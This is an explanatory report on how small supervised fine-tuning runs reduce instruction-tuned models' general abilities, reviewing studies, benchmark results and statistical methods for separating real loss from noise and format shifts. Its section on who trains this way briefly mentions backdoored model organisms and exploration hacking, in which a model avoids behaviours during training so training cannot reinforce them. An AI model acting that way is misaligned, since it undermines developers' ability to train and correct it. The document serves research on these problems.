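# Capability loss from small-scale supervised fine-tuning of instruction-tuned models

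## What does it mean to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on a small dataset?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on pairs of prompts and answers. The model learns to reproduce each answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers use SFT on millions of examples to help turn a text predictor into an assistant. Firms and researchers then often use it again on the finished assistant, with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, to teach it a task, a style or a value.

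This second round of training sometimes lowers performance on abilities the new data was not meant to change, which this report calls capability loss. For example, a model trained to write headlines may get worse at writing code or at keeping to a word limit. In other cases there is no measurable loss. Most papers call capability loss "forgetting", but this report uses that word without implying that the model has lost the knowledge itself. Retention is how much of its earlier performance the model keeps.

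### Who trains this way

Firms fine-tune a general model to fit it to their own work. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on domain-specific data as a common way to adapt a model to specialised tasks. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained models on five modest tasks: simplifying text, writing headlines, replying with empathy, guessing the question behind a passage and explaining why two sentences are unrelated. They believe that practitioners rarely check a model's general abilities after such training, though they offer no survey evidence.

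AI safety researchers also use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to install or remove a behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) points out that several lines of work rely on SFT but rarely learn from one another. Alignment training teaches a model to act on a written statement of values, which *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses to reduce misbehaviour by AI agents. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study it. One example is a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers typically build model organisms by SFT on an already trained model. Researchers also study toy models, which have a trait simple enough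 to count, such as putting every final answer in a box.

The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* presents SFT on another model's answers as a central technique for removing exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that the training cannot reinforce them. Capability loss complicates all this work. For example, a model organism that has also become bad at reasoning is a poor stand-in for a capable model with a hidden flaw.

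### The stages a model has already passed through

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and intermediate versions of a whole model family, so the stages of training are unusually easy to follow. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. They then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion to get them used to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and holds a conversation only incidentally.

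Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.25 million examples, most of them with long written-out reasoning. The next stage was preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a reward, often from an automatic check, makes the successful ones more likely.

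These stages improve some abilities more than others. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.3 after SFT and 86.4 at the end of an extended RL run. Between the same two points, its score on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 78.1. Its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6 with preference tuning, then rose about thirteen points to 93.8 with RL. The model therefore had nearly all of its knowledge before RL began, so a later fine-tuning run that disturbs what RL added could hurt instruction following without changing the knowledge score.

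The Qwen models, which are fine-tuned in much of the research on forgetting, have a more complicated training history. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. The largest models then went through SFT on long reasoning, RL on problems with checkable answers, a second round of SFT that taught them to answer without reasoning when asked, and a final, broader round of RL. Most of the smaller models instead learned from the outputs of larger Qwen models.

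That second round of SFT posed the same problem as small-scale fine-tuning, since it came after RL had built up the model's reasoning. To keep the extra SFT from hurting performance, the Qwen team had the RL-trained model write the reasoning examples and then filtered them.

### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For SFT it is the negative log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it, added up over the answer. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it in the standard way, here with simplified symbols:

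$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns with its current weights $\theta$.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the training answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented for this example), their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, which add up to a loss of 3.22 before rounding. Most of the loss comes from "Paris". The model may be able to name the capital correctly, but it gives "Paris" a low probability as the first token because it would normally open with "The capital of France is". If training raises that probability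 to 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss drops to 1.83. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so the other possible first tokens lose a total of 0.3.

The model mostly learns from this example to be brief. Such a change in the form of answers (their length, their layout, whether they contain reasoning) is a format shift when it carries over from the fine-tuning data to other prompts. The change can be harmful for a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) notes that SFT on short answers suppresses the long reasoning such a model already has.

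The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), for example, masks them when training small Llama models, so the model is updated only on the answer and its reasoning. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the supplied answer, whereas in use it continues from its own output.

The loss is computed only on the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset, so it can keep falling while the model gets worse at arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training loss on the new task and in how far the weights had moved, but neither noticeably distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

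### Training settings, and what counts as small

At each training step, the software computes the loss on a few examples and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and the learning rate sets how large the shift is. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, which researchers can test separately. For example, *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) evaluates its models every 100 steps, twenty times over three epochs, to see when their reasoning disappears.

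The number of training steps is the number of examples times epochs, divided by the batch size. Riemer and colleagues used 1,000 examples per task, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001, so each epoch took 125 steps. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Joshi and colleagues, who updated the model's weights directly, trained for two epochs on 2,674 chemistry questions, which takes about 334 steps at a batch size of 16 or 84 at 64. They tried learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, a twentyfold range. At a learning rate of zero, the model would neither learn nor forget, so the practical question is how much it can learn before forgetting becomes serious.

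"Small-scale" here means a few hundred to about ten thousand examples and, typically, a few hundred update steps. Olmo 3, by comparison, was trained on 2.25 million SFT examples. A small run may still have a large effect. In the first RL stage described in the Qwen report, 170 steps on only 3,995 problems raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1, although those steps were much heavier than the ones in a small SFT run, with large batches and many attempts at each problem. Most of the evidence on capability loss comes from open models of 1 to 235 billion parameters, and the size of the losses may well differ in the largest commercial systems.

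### Who wrote the answers, and when

The student is the model being trained. If another model wrote the training answers, that model is the teacher, and De la Fuente and Conmy call its answers off-model. On-model answers are ones the student wrote itself, whatever prompt it was given.

An older distinction is based on when the answers are generated. On-policy data are answers sampled during training from the current version of the student, so they change as the student changes. All other data are off-policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows how small the difference can be. In both of its training set-ups, the model generates its own answers and a filter keeps the correct, reasonably short ones. The on-policy version keeps generating new answers as it trains, while the off-policy version generates a large batch and trains on that fixed set for an epoch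 before generating another.

Papers often use "off-policy" loosely for both ideas, but data can be off-policy in one sense and not the other. In an experiment from the LessWrong post, a model was told to talk like a pirate, then trained on its own answers under a normal system prompt. The data are on-model because the student wrote them, but they are also off-policy because the student would hardly ever produce them under a normal prompt.

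| Training answers | Did the student write them? | Fresh from its current state? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher's answers | No | No | Off-model, off-policy |
| The student's pirate answers, used without the pirate prompt | Yes | No | On-model, off-policy |
| The student's ordinary answers, collected once before training | Yes | Only at the very start | On-model, off-policy |
| New answers from the student throughout training | Yes | Yes | On-model, on-policy |

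### How far a model has moved

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible outputs $a$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to things that are common under $P$. In the Paris example, suppose only two openings are possible. The original model starts with "The" 90% of the time and "Paris" 10% of the time; after fine-tuning, the split is even. The divergence is 0.37 with the original model as $P$ and 0.51 with the fine-tuned model as $P$. Papers differ on which model comes first. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, put the original model first and estimate the divergence from 100 examples. Riemer and colleagues put the fine-tuned model first and add the divergence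 to the loss as a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The choice of prompts also matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures the divergence on the new task, where the model is expected to change. A high value there does not prove damage, since a model can change its wording a great deal and still get the same questions right. Finding out whether an ability has declined requires testing it.

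### The benchmarks

The usual test for capability loss is to run a set of benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and compare the average scores. A fall from 70% to 63% is a loss of 7 percentage points, or 10% of the original score, and papers report either figure. Many also call the starting model the "base model" even when it is already instruction-tuned.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What the model has to produce |
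|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | A choice among fixed options |
| TruthfulQA | Preferring true answers to common misconceptions | A choice among fixed options, in the version used most here |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | A choice among fixed options, usually after written reasoning |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | A written response, which a program checks |
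| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | A written solution with a final answer |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | Code, which the tester runs |

IFEval, MATH-500 and HumanEval are generative benchmarks, meaning the model must write out an answer. Multiple-choice benchmarks may require very little writing. In the LessWrong experiments, MMLU needs a single token, while MATH-500 generally needs a long chain of reasoning, so a model that no longer reasons at length could fail MATH-500 and keep its MMLU score.

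Studies can run the same benchmark in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues have their models reason in writing before choosing an option on MMLU and GPQA, so both tests depend on the text the models generate. IFEval has several scoring rules. The Qwen team reports the strict score per prompt, which fails a whole response if it breaks one instruction. Joshi and colleagues count each instruction separately and apply a looser check. If one model scores 73 under one rule and another scores 83 under the other, the difference is little evidence of which model follows instructions better.

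## How much capability is lost, and under what conditions?

One model lost almost a third of its average benchmark score after fine-tuning on 1,000 short writing examples, while other models trained on ten to forty times as many examples and kept nearly all of theirs. Dataset size alone therefore explains little. The studies also used different models, data, settings and tests, so most comparisons between them are rough.

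### A large loss from 1,000 examples

Riemer and colleagues give the clearest example of a large loss from a small dataset. Their paper is mainly about remedies, but its baseline is ordinary fine-tuning. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on each of the five writing tasks separately, each time with 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0001. The LoRA corrections had rank 32 (the rank limits how complex the correction can be) and amounted to less than half a percent of each model's parameters. The results are averages over seven runs per task with different random seeds, so a single unlucky run cannot explain them.

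Riemer and colleagues measured learning by comparing the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts with reference answers, using BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Each model scored around 81 before training. They measured loss by averaging scores on six benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, IFEval, HumanEval, HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

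| Model size | Six-benchmark average before | After | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the starting score | Gain on the new task, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

After training on one modest writing task, the 14-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower average score than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had without that training.

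Riemer and colleagues do not report the number of training epochs or the scores on individual benchmarks, both of which would help to explain the result. The average alone is compatible with quite different kinds of damage. An average fall of 20.9 points across six tests is a total of about 125 points. If the four multiple-choice scores held steady, HumanEval and IFEval lost all 125 points between them, out of at most 200, which is close to collapse. If those two did not collapse, the multiple-choice scores must have fallen as well.

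In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the loss was on tests with written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Some of the loss that Riemer and colleagues measured may be a format shift, with models answering a coding test in the style of a headline, but their averages cannot show how much.

### Do larger models forget more?

In the baseline experiment, the loss grew with every increase in model size. Riemer and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 paper by Ramasesh and colleagues, which suggested that larger models forget less, and they warn practitioners not to be reassured by the earlier result. The loss also grew as a share of the starting score, so they reject the explanation that larger models lose more because they start with higher scores.

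That argument is weaker because part of each starting score comes from guessing. A model that picked options at random on the four multiple-choice tests and scored zero on the other two would average about 20 points. After subtracting those 20 points from the starting scores, the four models lost roughly 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of what remained. The largest model still lost the most and the smallest the least, but the trend is flatter, and the two middle sizes lost about the same share.

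A bigger problem is that Riemer and colleagues chose the settings from preliminary runs with the 3-billion-parameter model and then used them for every size. A learning rate that suits a 3-billion-parameter model may be too high for one with 14 billion, in which case part of the larger model's loss comes from the unsuitable learning rate. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, they found severe losses at some settings and little or none at others, as they had with the 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline experiment therefore shows that larger Qwen2.5 models lose more with one set of settings, but not whether they would still lose more if each model were trained with the settings that suit it best.

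Other studies report conflicting results. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU. Riemer and colleagues modelled their five tasks on that study and cite its numbers to support their own.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on some language pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept far more of its ability to translate between other languages than the 0.5-billion-parameter version did.

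*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) also provides evidence that larger models lose less capability, though the evidence is weaker than the paper implies. After LoRA training on data about human behaviour, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, fell by 25 points in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 12 points in one with 14 billion. The paper suggests that a larger model has room for both the old ability and the new one. However, the three models of the same family between those sizes lost 15, 5 and 17 points, so the loss did not shrink steadily with size.

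In the broadest comparison, *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Each model trained for one epoch with the same configuration on 60,000 examples, half legal or medical and half general. On tests drawn from 28 benchmarks, they found no consistent relation between model size and capability loss overall, although smaller models did worse on some abilities, such as citing sources correctly.

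The model family mattered more. After training on the legal mixture, the Llama models lost 13.5% of their original instruction-following score, compared with 2.9% for Gemma and 2.1% for Qwen. Gemma lost the most on knowledge and skills, 11.3%, while Qwen stayed stable. Because Qwen lost the least here, this suggests that the Qwen2.5 results aren't typical of all models, and it makes the large losses in the baseline experiment more surprising.

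The studies may disagree partly because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. If so, the amount of earlier training matters as well as the number of parameters, and a comparison within one commercial family may not separate their effects. Larger size does not reliably protect against capability loss in any of these studies, and they provide little evidence about models beyond 80 billion parameters.

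### Losses in published reasoning models

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss, averaging 33.2 points on general capabilities across 19 fine-tuned models, each compared with the instruction-tuned model it came from. In exchange, the mathematics models went from 11.3% to 56.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, and the coding models went from 20.1% to 55.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

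Much of this training was not small-scale. Sixteen of the 19 models are public mathematics and coding models. Various groups built them from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training most of them on long written-out reasoning. Tang and colleagues do not list the amount of data or the settings for each one. They trained the other three models themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals, updating all the weights over ten epochs on 40,000 English meal descriptions (1,570 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001).

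The average of 33.2 also depends heavily on the nutrition models. It is the unweighted mean of eleven results, two of which are drops of more than 75 points in those three models. Without those two results, the mean is 23.7.

| Test | Models | Parent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Mathematics | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics problems with formatting rules (MathIF), all rules obeyed | Mathematics | 50.1 | 21.3 |
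| "Answer" written in the language of the question | Mathematics | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| IFEval | Coding | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Exactly three comment lines in a program | Coding | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Reading comprehension, English (SQuAD2.0) | Coding | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Reading comprehension, French (FQuAD2.0) | Coding | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | Coding | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Reasoning about actions and plans (ACPBench) | Coding | 77.0 | 65.9 |
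| Reply in the language of the meal description | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Recognising that the input is not food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The two nutrition results are extreme, but they show only that a trained habit overrode an explicit instruction. The prompt asked the models to reply in the language of the description and to point out when the input was not food. All the training inputs were English meal descriptions, so a model could fit every example without switching language or rejecting an input. It then answered every other input in English and treated it as food, even assigning carbohydrates to "Hello, world!". The scoring looked for stock English phrases from the training answers, such as "contributes about", so it does not measure whether the model still understands Spanish.

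The fall in strict instruction following from 50.1% to 21.3% was measured on MathIF, where a response must solve a problem while obeying rules such as writing only in lowercase. Correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0% on the same questions. In one case, the fine-tuned model found the right remainder of a polynomial but broke the lowercase rule by calling it R. Such an answer fails a user who needs both a correct solution and compliance with the rules, but the model could still do the mathematics.

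Layout is a weaker explanation for the losses on the reading tests. A language model judged whether those answers were correct, so an unusual format should have mattered less, yet the coding models still lost 15 to 34 points. One of them, with 14 billion parameters, lost 73.4 points on questions within a conversation. These results are good evidence that heavy training on reasoning or code can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, but weak evidence about the effects of a run of a few hundred steps.

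### Training that cost little

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to change a model's values by training it on survey answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten values, such as security and achievement, and turned them into about 16,000 questions asking for a rating from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on answers that set that value's ratings to 1 and kept the model's usual ratings for the others.

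The recipe was not a gentle one. The learning rate was 0.0001, as in the baseline experiment of Riemer and colleagues, the rank was 256 instead of 32, and training could run for up to ten epochs, though it stopped early once progress stalled. Averaged over the ten resulting versions of each model, the losses were still small:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
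| Falcon3 7B | 68.1 | 65.9 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 87.2 |

All six scores fell, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 points. These are averages over ten versions, so one version could have done much worse. Even so, models trained to reply with only a digit still solved math word problems almost as well as before.

The reason may be that training had little to change, although Nie and colleagues did not test this. For the nine values left alone, the correct answer in training was the rating the model usually gave anyway. Each answer was also a single digit. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much a model has to learn, since 1,000 replies of 30 tokens each would contain 30,000 answer tokens, nearly twice as many as 16,000 ratings.

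MMLU and GSM8K might miss damage to instruction following, which accounts for much of the loss elsewhere. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 conversations to give a one-token verdict on whether a request was harmful. They found no change in its scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, or on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test than MMLU.

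Losses can be small with longer answers too. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The training used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. MMLU fell by 2.6 points, GSM8K by 1.5 and HumanEval by 0.6. The paper credits QLoRA with preventing forgetting.

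Another QLoRA study, *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It trained models to plan with a fixed catalogue of software tools. After training, a Qwen3 model's score on 100 general multiple-choice questions fell from 75% to 46%, and a Gemma model's fell from 84% to 67%. A 100-question test is imprecise, but chance would not produce a 29-point fall. The result also shows that fine-tuning does not always preserve multiple-choice scores.

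Testing only a few capabilities can miss a loss entirely. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in the study by Thede and colleagues gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

### What separates the large losses from the small ones

Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, because the researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In the clearest example, Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on the same chemistry questions with different learning rates and batch sizes. Capability fell by 1.4 points with one combination and 8.5 with another, for nearly the same gain on the new task.

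The content of the training data also matters. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small Llama models to report on their own internal states, using several kinds of data. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score stayed at 69.6 after training on one kind but fell to 61.8 after training on another. That 7.8-point drop is larger than the whole loss in the survey study, though the paper calls it modest at most. The 1-billion-parameter model lost 5.5 points on the second kind of data, less than the larger model, and 2.4 points on the first, where the larger model lost nothing, so the effect of model size also depended on the data.

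Training on a narrow subject does not seem to cause the forgetting. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training mixture with the same amount of general instruction data and kept everything else fixed. Forgetting did not consistently decrease, since some abilities declined less and others declined more.

Within one kind of task, training on more data can increase capability loss. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* found that the loss grew with the number of training sentences, and that a shift towards forgetting appeared at 120,000 sentences. That is far more than a small run uses, and the result is not evidence that a few thousand examples are safe.

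Comparisons between studies are only suggestive. The survey training and the baseline writing experiment both used LoRA at the same learning rate on models of similar size, but their capability losses were very different. The short, familiar answers in the survey data may explain this, but the two studies also used different model families and benchmarks, and the survey study stopped training early. The two QLoRA studies are also hard to compare because their data and tests differ. The table lists the main studies and the contrasts that each one controlled.

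| Study | Training data | Amount | Models and settings | Change outside the task | Controlled contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Short written answers, five tasks | 1,000 examples per task | Qwen2.5 1.5B to 14B; LoRA rank 32; learning rate 0.0001; epochs not stated | −9.3 to −20.9 points, six-benchmark average | Model size, at one recipe |
| Joshi and colleagues | Chemistry questions | The same question set in every run | Qwen2.5 7B; all weights; two epochs; several learning rates | −1.4 or −8.5 points, average of nine ability categories | Learning rate and batch size |
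| Tang and colleagues, nutrition models | Nutrition estimates for English meal descriptions | 40,000 examples | Three models, 4B to 8B; all weights; ten epochs; learning rate 0.00001 | −75 to −76 points on two narrow tests | None that explains the loss |
| Tang and colleagues, public models | Mostly long reasoning, in mathematics or code | Not listed | 16 models, 1.5B to 32B; settings vary | −11 to −40 points, depending on the test | None that explains the loss |
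| Thede and colleagues | Half legal or medical, half general | 60,000 examples | Seven models, 4B to 80B; one epoch; same recipe for all | −2.1% to −13.5% of the instruction-following score, by family, after legal training | Model choice; legal against general data |
| Nie and colleagues | One-digit survey ratings | About 16,000 examples, including those held out for testing | Three models, 7B to 8B; LoRA rank 256; learning rate 0.0001; up to ten epochs | −0.2 to −2.3 points on MMLU and GSM8K | None that explains the small loss |
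| Martin and Roger | One-token verdicts on harmful requests | 42,000 examples | Qwen3 8B; LoRA rank 32; learning rate from 0.0001 | No measurable change on IFEval or MMLU-Pro | None that explains the null result |

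## How can lost ability be told apart from noise and from a change in answer format?

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because of noise from the choice of questions, because the scorer cannot parse the form of its answers, or because it has lost the use of an ability. More than one of these causes can apply at once. Noise is the easiest to check because statistical methods can estimate its likely size.

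### Chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that could test the same ability, so every score contains some sampling error. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 questions before fine-tuning and 66% afterwards. If each version had answered its own random set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

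or 4.7 points, which is more than the fall itself.

But both versions answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A better comparison looks at individual answers. Suppose 14 answers went from right to wrong, 6 went from wrong to right, and the other 180 kept their marks. If $b$ and $c$ are the shares of questions that changed in each direction (here 0.07 and 0.03) and $N$ is the number of questions, the standard error is

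$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{N}}$$

This gives 2.2 points, less than half the first figure. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it gives 1.0 point, so chance becomes a poor explanation for a four-point fall.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact test based on the same idea, adapted from a 1947 paper by the statistician McNemar. If training made the model neither better nor worse, an answer that changed was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses produce 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time, so the result on 200 questions could still be luck. A hundred tosses produce 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 tries.

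Kübler and colleagues designed the test for compressed models, which usually answer most questions as before. Fine-tuning may change far more answers, which would make the pairing less useful. If 44 answers had gone from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, the score would still fall by four points, but the standard error would be 4.5 points.

Some answers change between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 questions. Rounding errors changed whether the answer was marked correct on 1.3% of them, but the average score moved by only 0.02 points. For two lower-precision versions of the model, about 9% of the marks changed. One version kept its accuracy, and the other lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain according to their test. Changed answers are therefore evidence of damage only if clearly more of them went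 from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

On a small test, one changed answer can look like lost ability. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 0.6-point fall in the study of FORM programming is a difference of one problem. The tool-use test in Joshi and colleagues' experiments has 97 questions, each worth about a point.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With nine independent benchmarks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an undamaged model has a 37% chance of being wrongly flagged on at least one. Kübler and colleagues deal with this by pooling all the answers into one test, or by simulating how large the worst drop would be by chance.

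Models can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* corrects for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. With four options, a model that scores 70% would get 10 of those points from lucky guesses. In the 200-question example, guessing alone would turn about 7 right answers wrong and about 7 wrong answers right. Guessing therefore inflates the number of apparently forgotten answers, but not the net fall in correct answers. With this correction, the paper found little forgetting in instruction-tuned Qwen models after training on small sets of reasoning examples.

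These calculations treat the fine-tuned model as fixed. A claim about a training recipe must also account for the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. If a recipe's true score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run tested on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 1.0, and adding questions cannot bring it below 2. Averaging three runs, as Joshi and colleagues do, would reduce it to about 1.5.

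Testing conditions can matter as much as the seed. De la Fuente and Conmy found an 8.3-point gap between two models' rates of misbehaviour, but it shrank to 0.2 points when they measured both models in the same session.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

Testers commonly score multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. In option scoring, they compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. This gives an answer to every question without the model writing a response, so a habit of replying too briefly or in an odd layout has little effect on the score. In the other method, the model writes a response and a program extracts the final answer from it.

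A strict extractor accepts only a set form, such as a letter after the words "Final answer" or a number in a box, and marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B because a parsing mismatch left even the unmodified model with a score close to zero. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* describes models that, after heavy training on code, answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter or buried the answer in Python code. The amount of forgetting it measured in such models depended heavily on the extraction method.

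A lenient extractor accepts anything that resembles an answer, such as the last option letter in the text. De la Fuente and Conmy warn that this can give credit for text that is not an answer. For example, a response that breaks off after "I can rule out option B" would be scored as answering B.

The limit on response length can also bias the comparison. De la Fuente and Conmy allow 20,000 tokens per response on GPQA because lower limits cut off the original model's normal reasoning. A tight limit would unfairly favor a fine-tuned model that had learned to be brief.

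A correct answer in the wrong form, such as the polynomial remainder that broke the lowercase rule, counts as a loss of instruction-following ability but not of mathematical ability.

The parse rate is the share of responses from which a final answer can be extracted. A low parse rate warns that format may explain part of a loss, but leaving out the unreadable responses creates a new error. In this invented example, the original model answers all 100 questions, while the fine-tuned model gives a readable answer to only 70:

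| | All 100 questions | The 70 that the fine-tuned model finished | The other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, correct | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned model, correct | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Original model, accuracy | 70% | 84% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned model, accuracy | 55% | 79% | 0% |

The fine-tuned model's readable answers are right 79% of the time, but it finished mostly the easier questions. That figure should be compared with the original model's 84% on the same questions, rather than with its overall 70%. Of the 15-point fall, 4 points come from questions that the fine-tuned model finished but got wrong, and 11 from questions it did not finish.

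The matched comparison shows a real loss on the finished questions, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the other 30. The model may have stopped early out of habit, or it may have repeated the same steps because the problem was now too hard for it. De la Fuente and Conmy used this comparison on an alignment-trained model that often gave no final answer, and also found lower accuracy on the finished questions.

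### When the reasoning disappears

A format shift can also remove a model's reasoning. Models such as Qwen3 write their reasoning between two special markers before they answer, but ordinary fine-tuning data contain only the answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* studies four reasoning models fine-tuned on such data: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

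Each model was trained with LoRA for three epochs on 2,674 chemistry questions, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The training answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning between markers. A program sorted the models' responses by whether the reasoning was complete, empty, missing or cut off before the closing marker. Each test used 256 questions, and the results are averages over two seeds.

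On chemistry, the share of Qwen's responses with complete reasoning fell from 73% to zero, while its accuracy rose from 29% to 54%. A check of accuracy alone would have recorded only the improvement. The training data contained no school mathematics, but reasoning often disappeared there too, in GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Complete reasoning before | Complete reasoning after | Accuracy after, where reasoning was complete |
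|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% | 79.5% | 98.4% | 60.2% | 98.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 96.5% | 41.4% | 99.6% | 44.9% | 92.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 85.9% | 69.9% | 93.8% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 94.5% | 92.4% | 100% | 99.4% | 92.5% |

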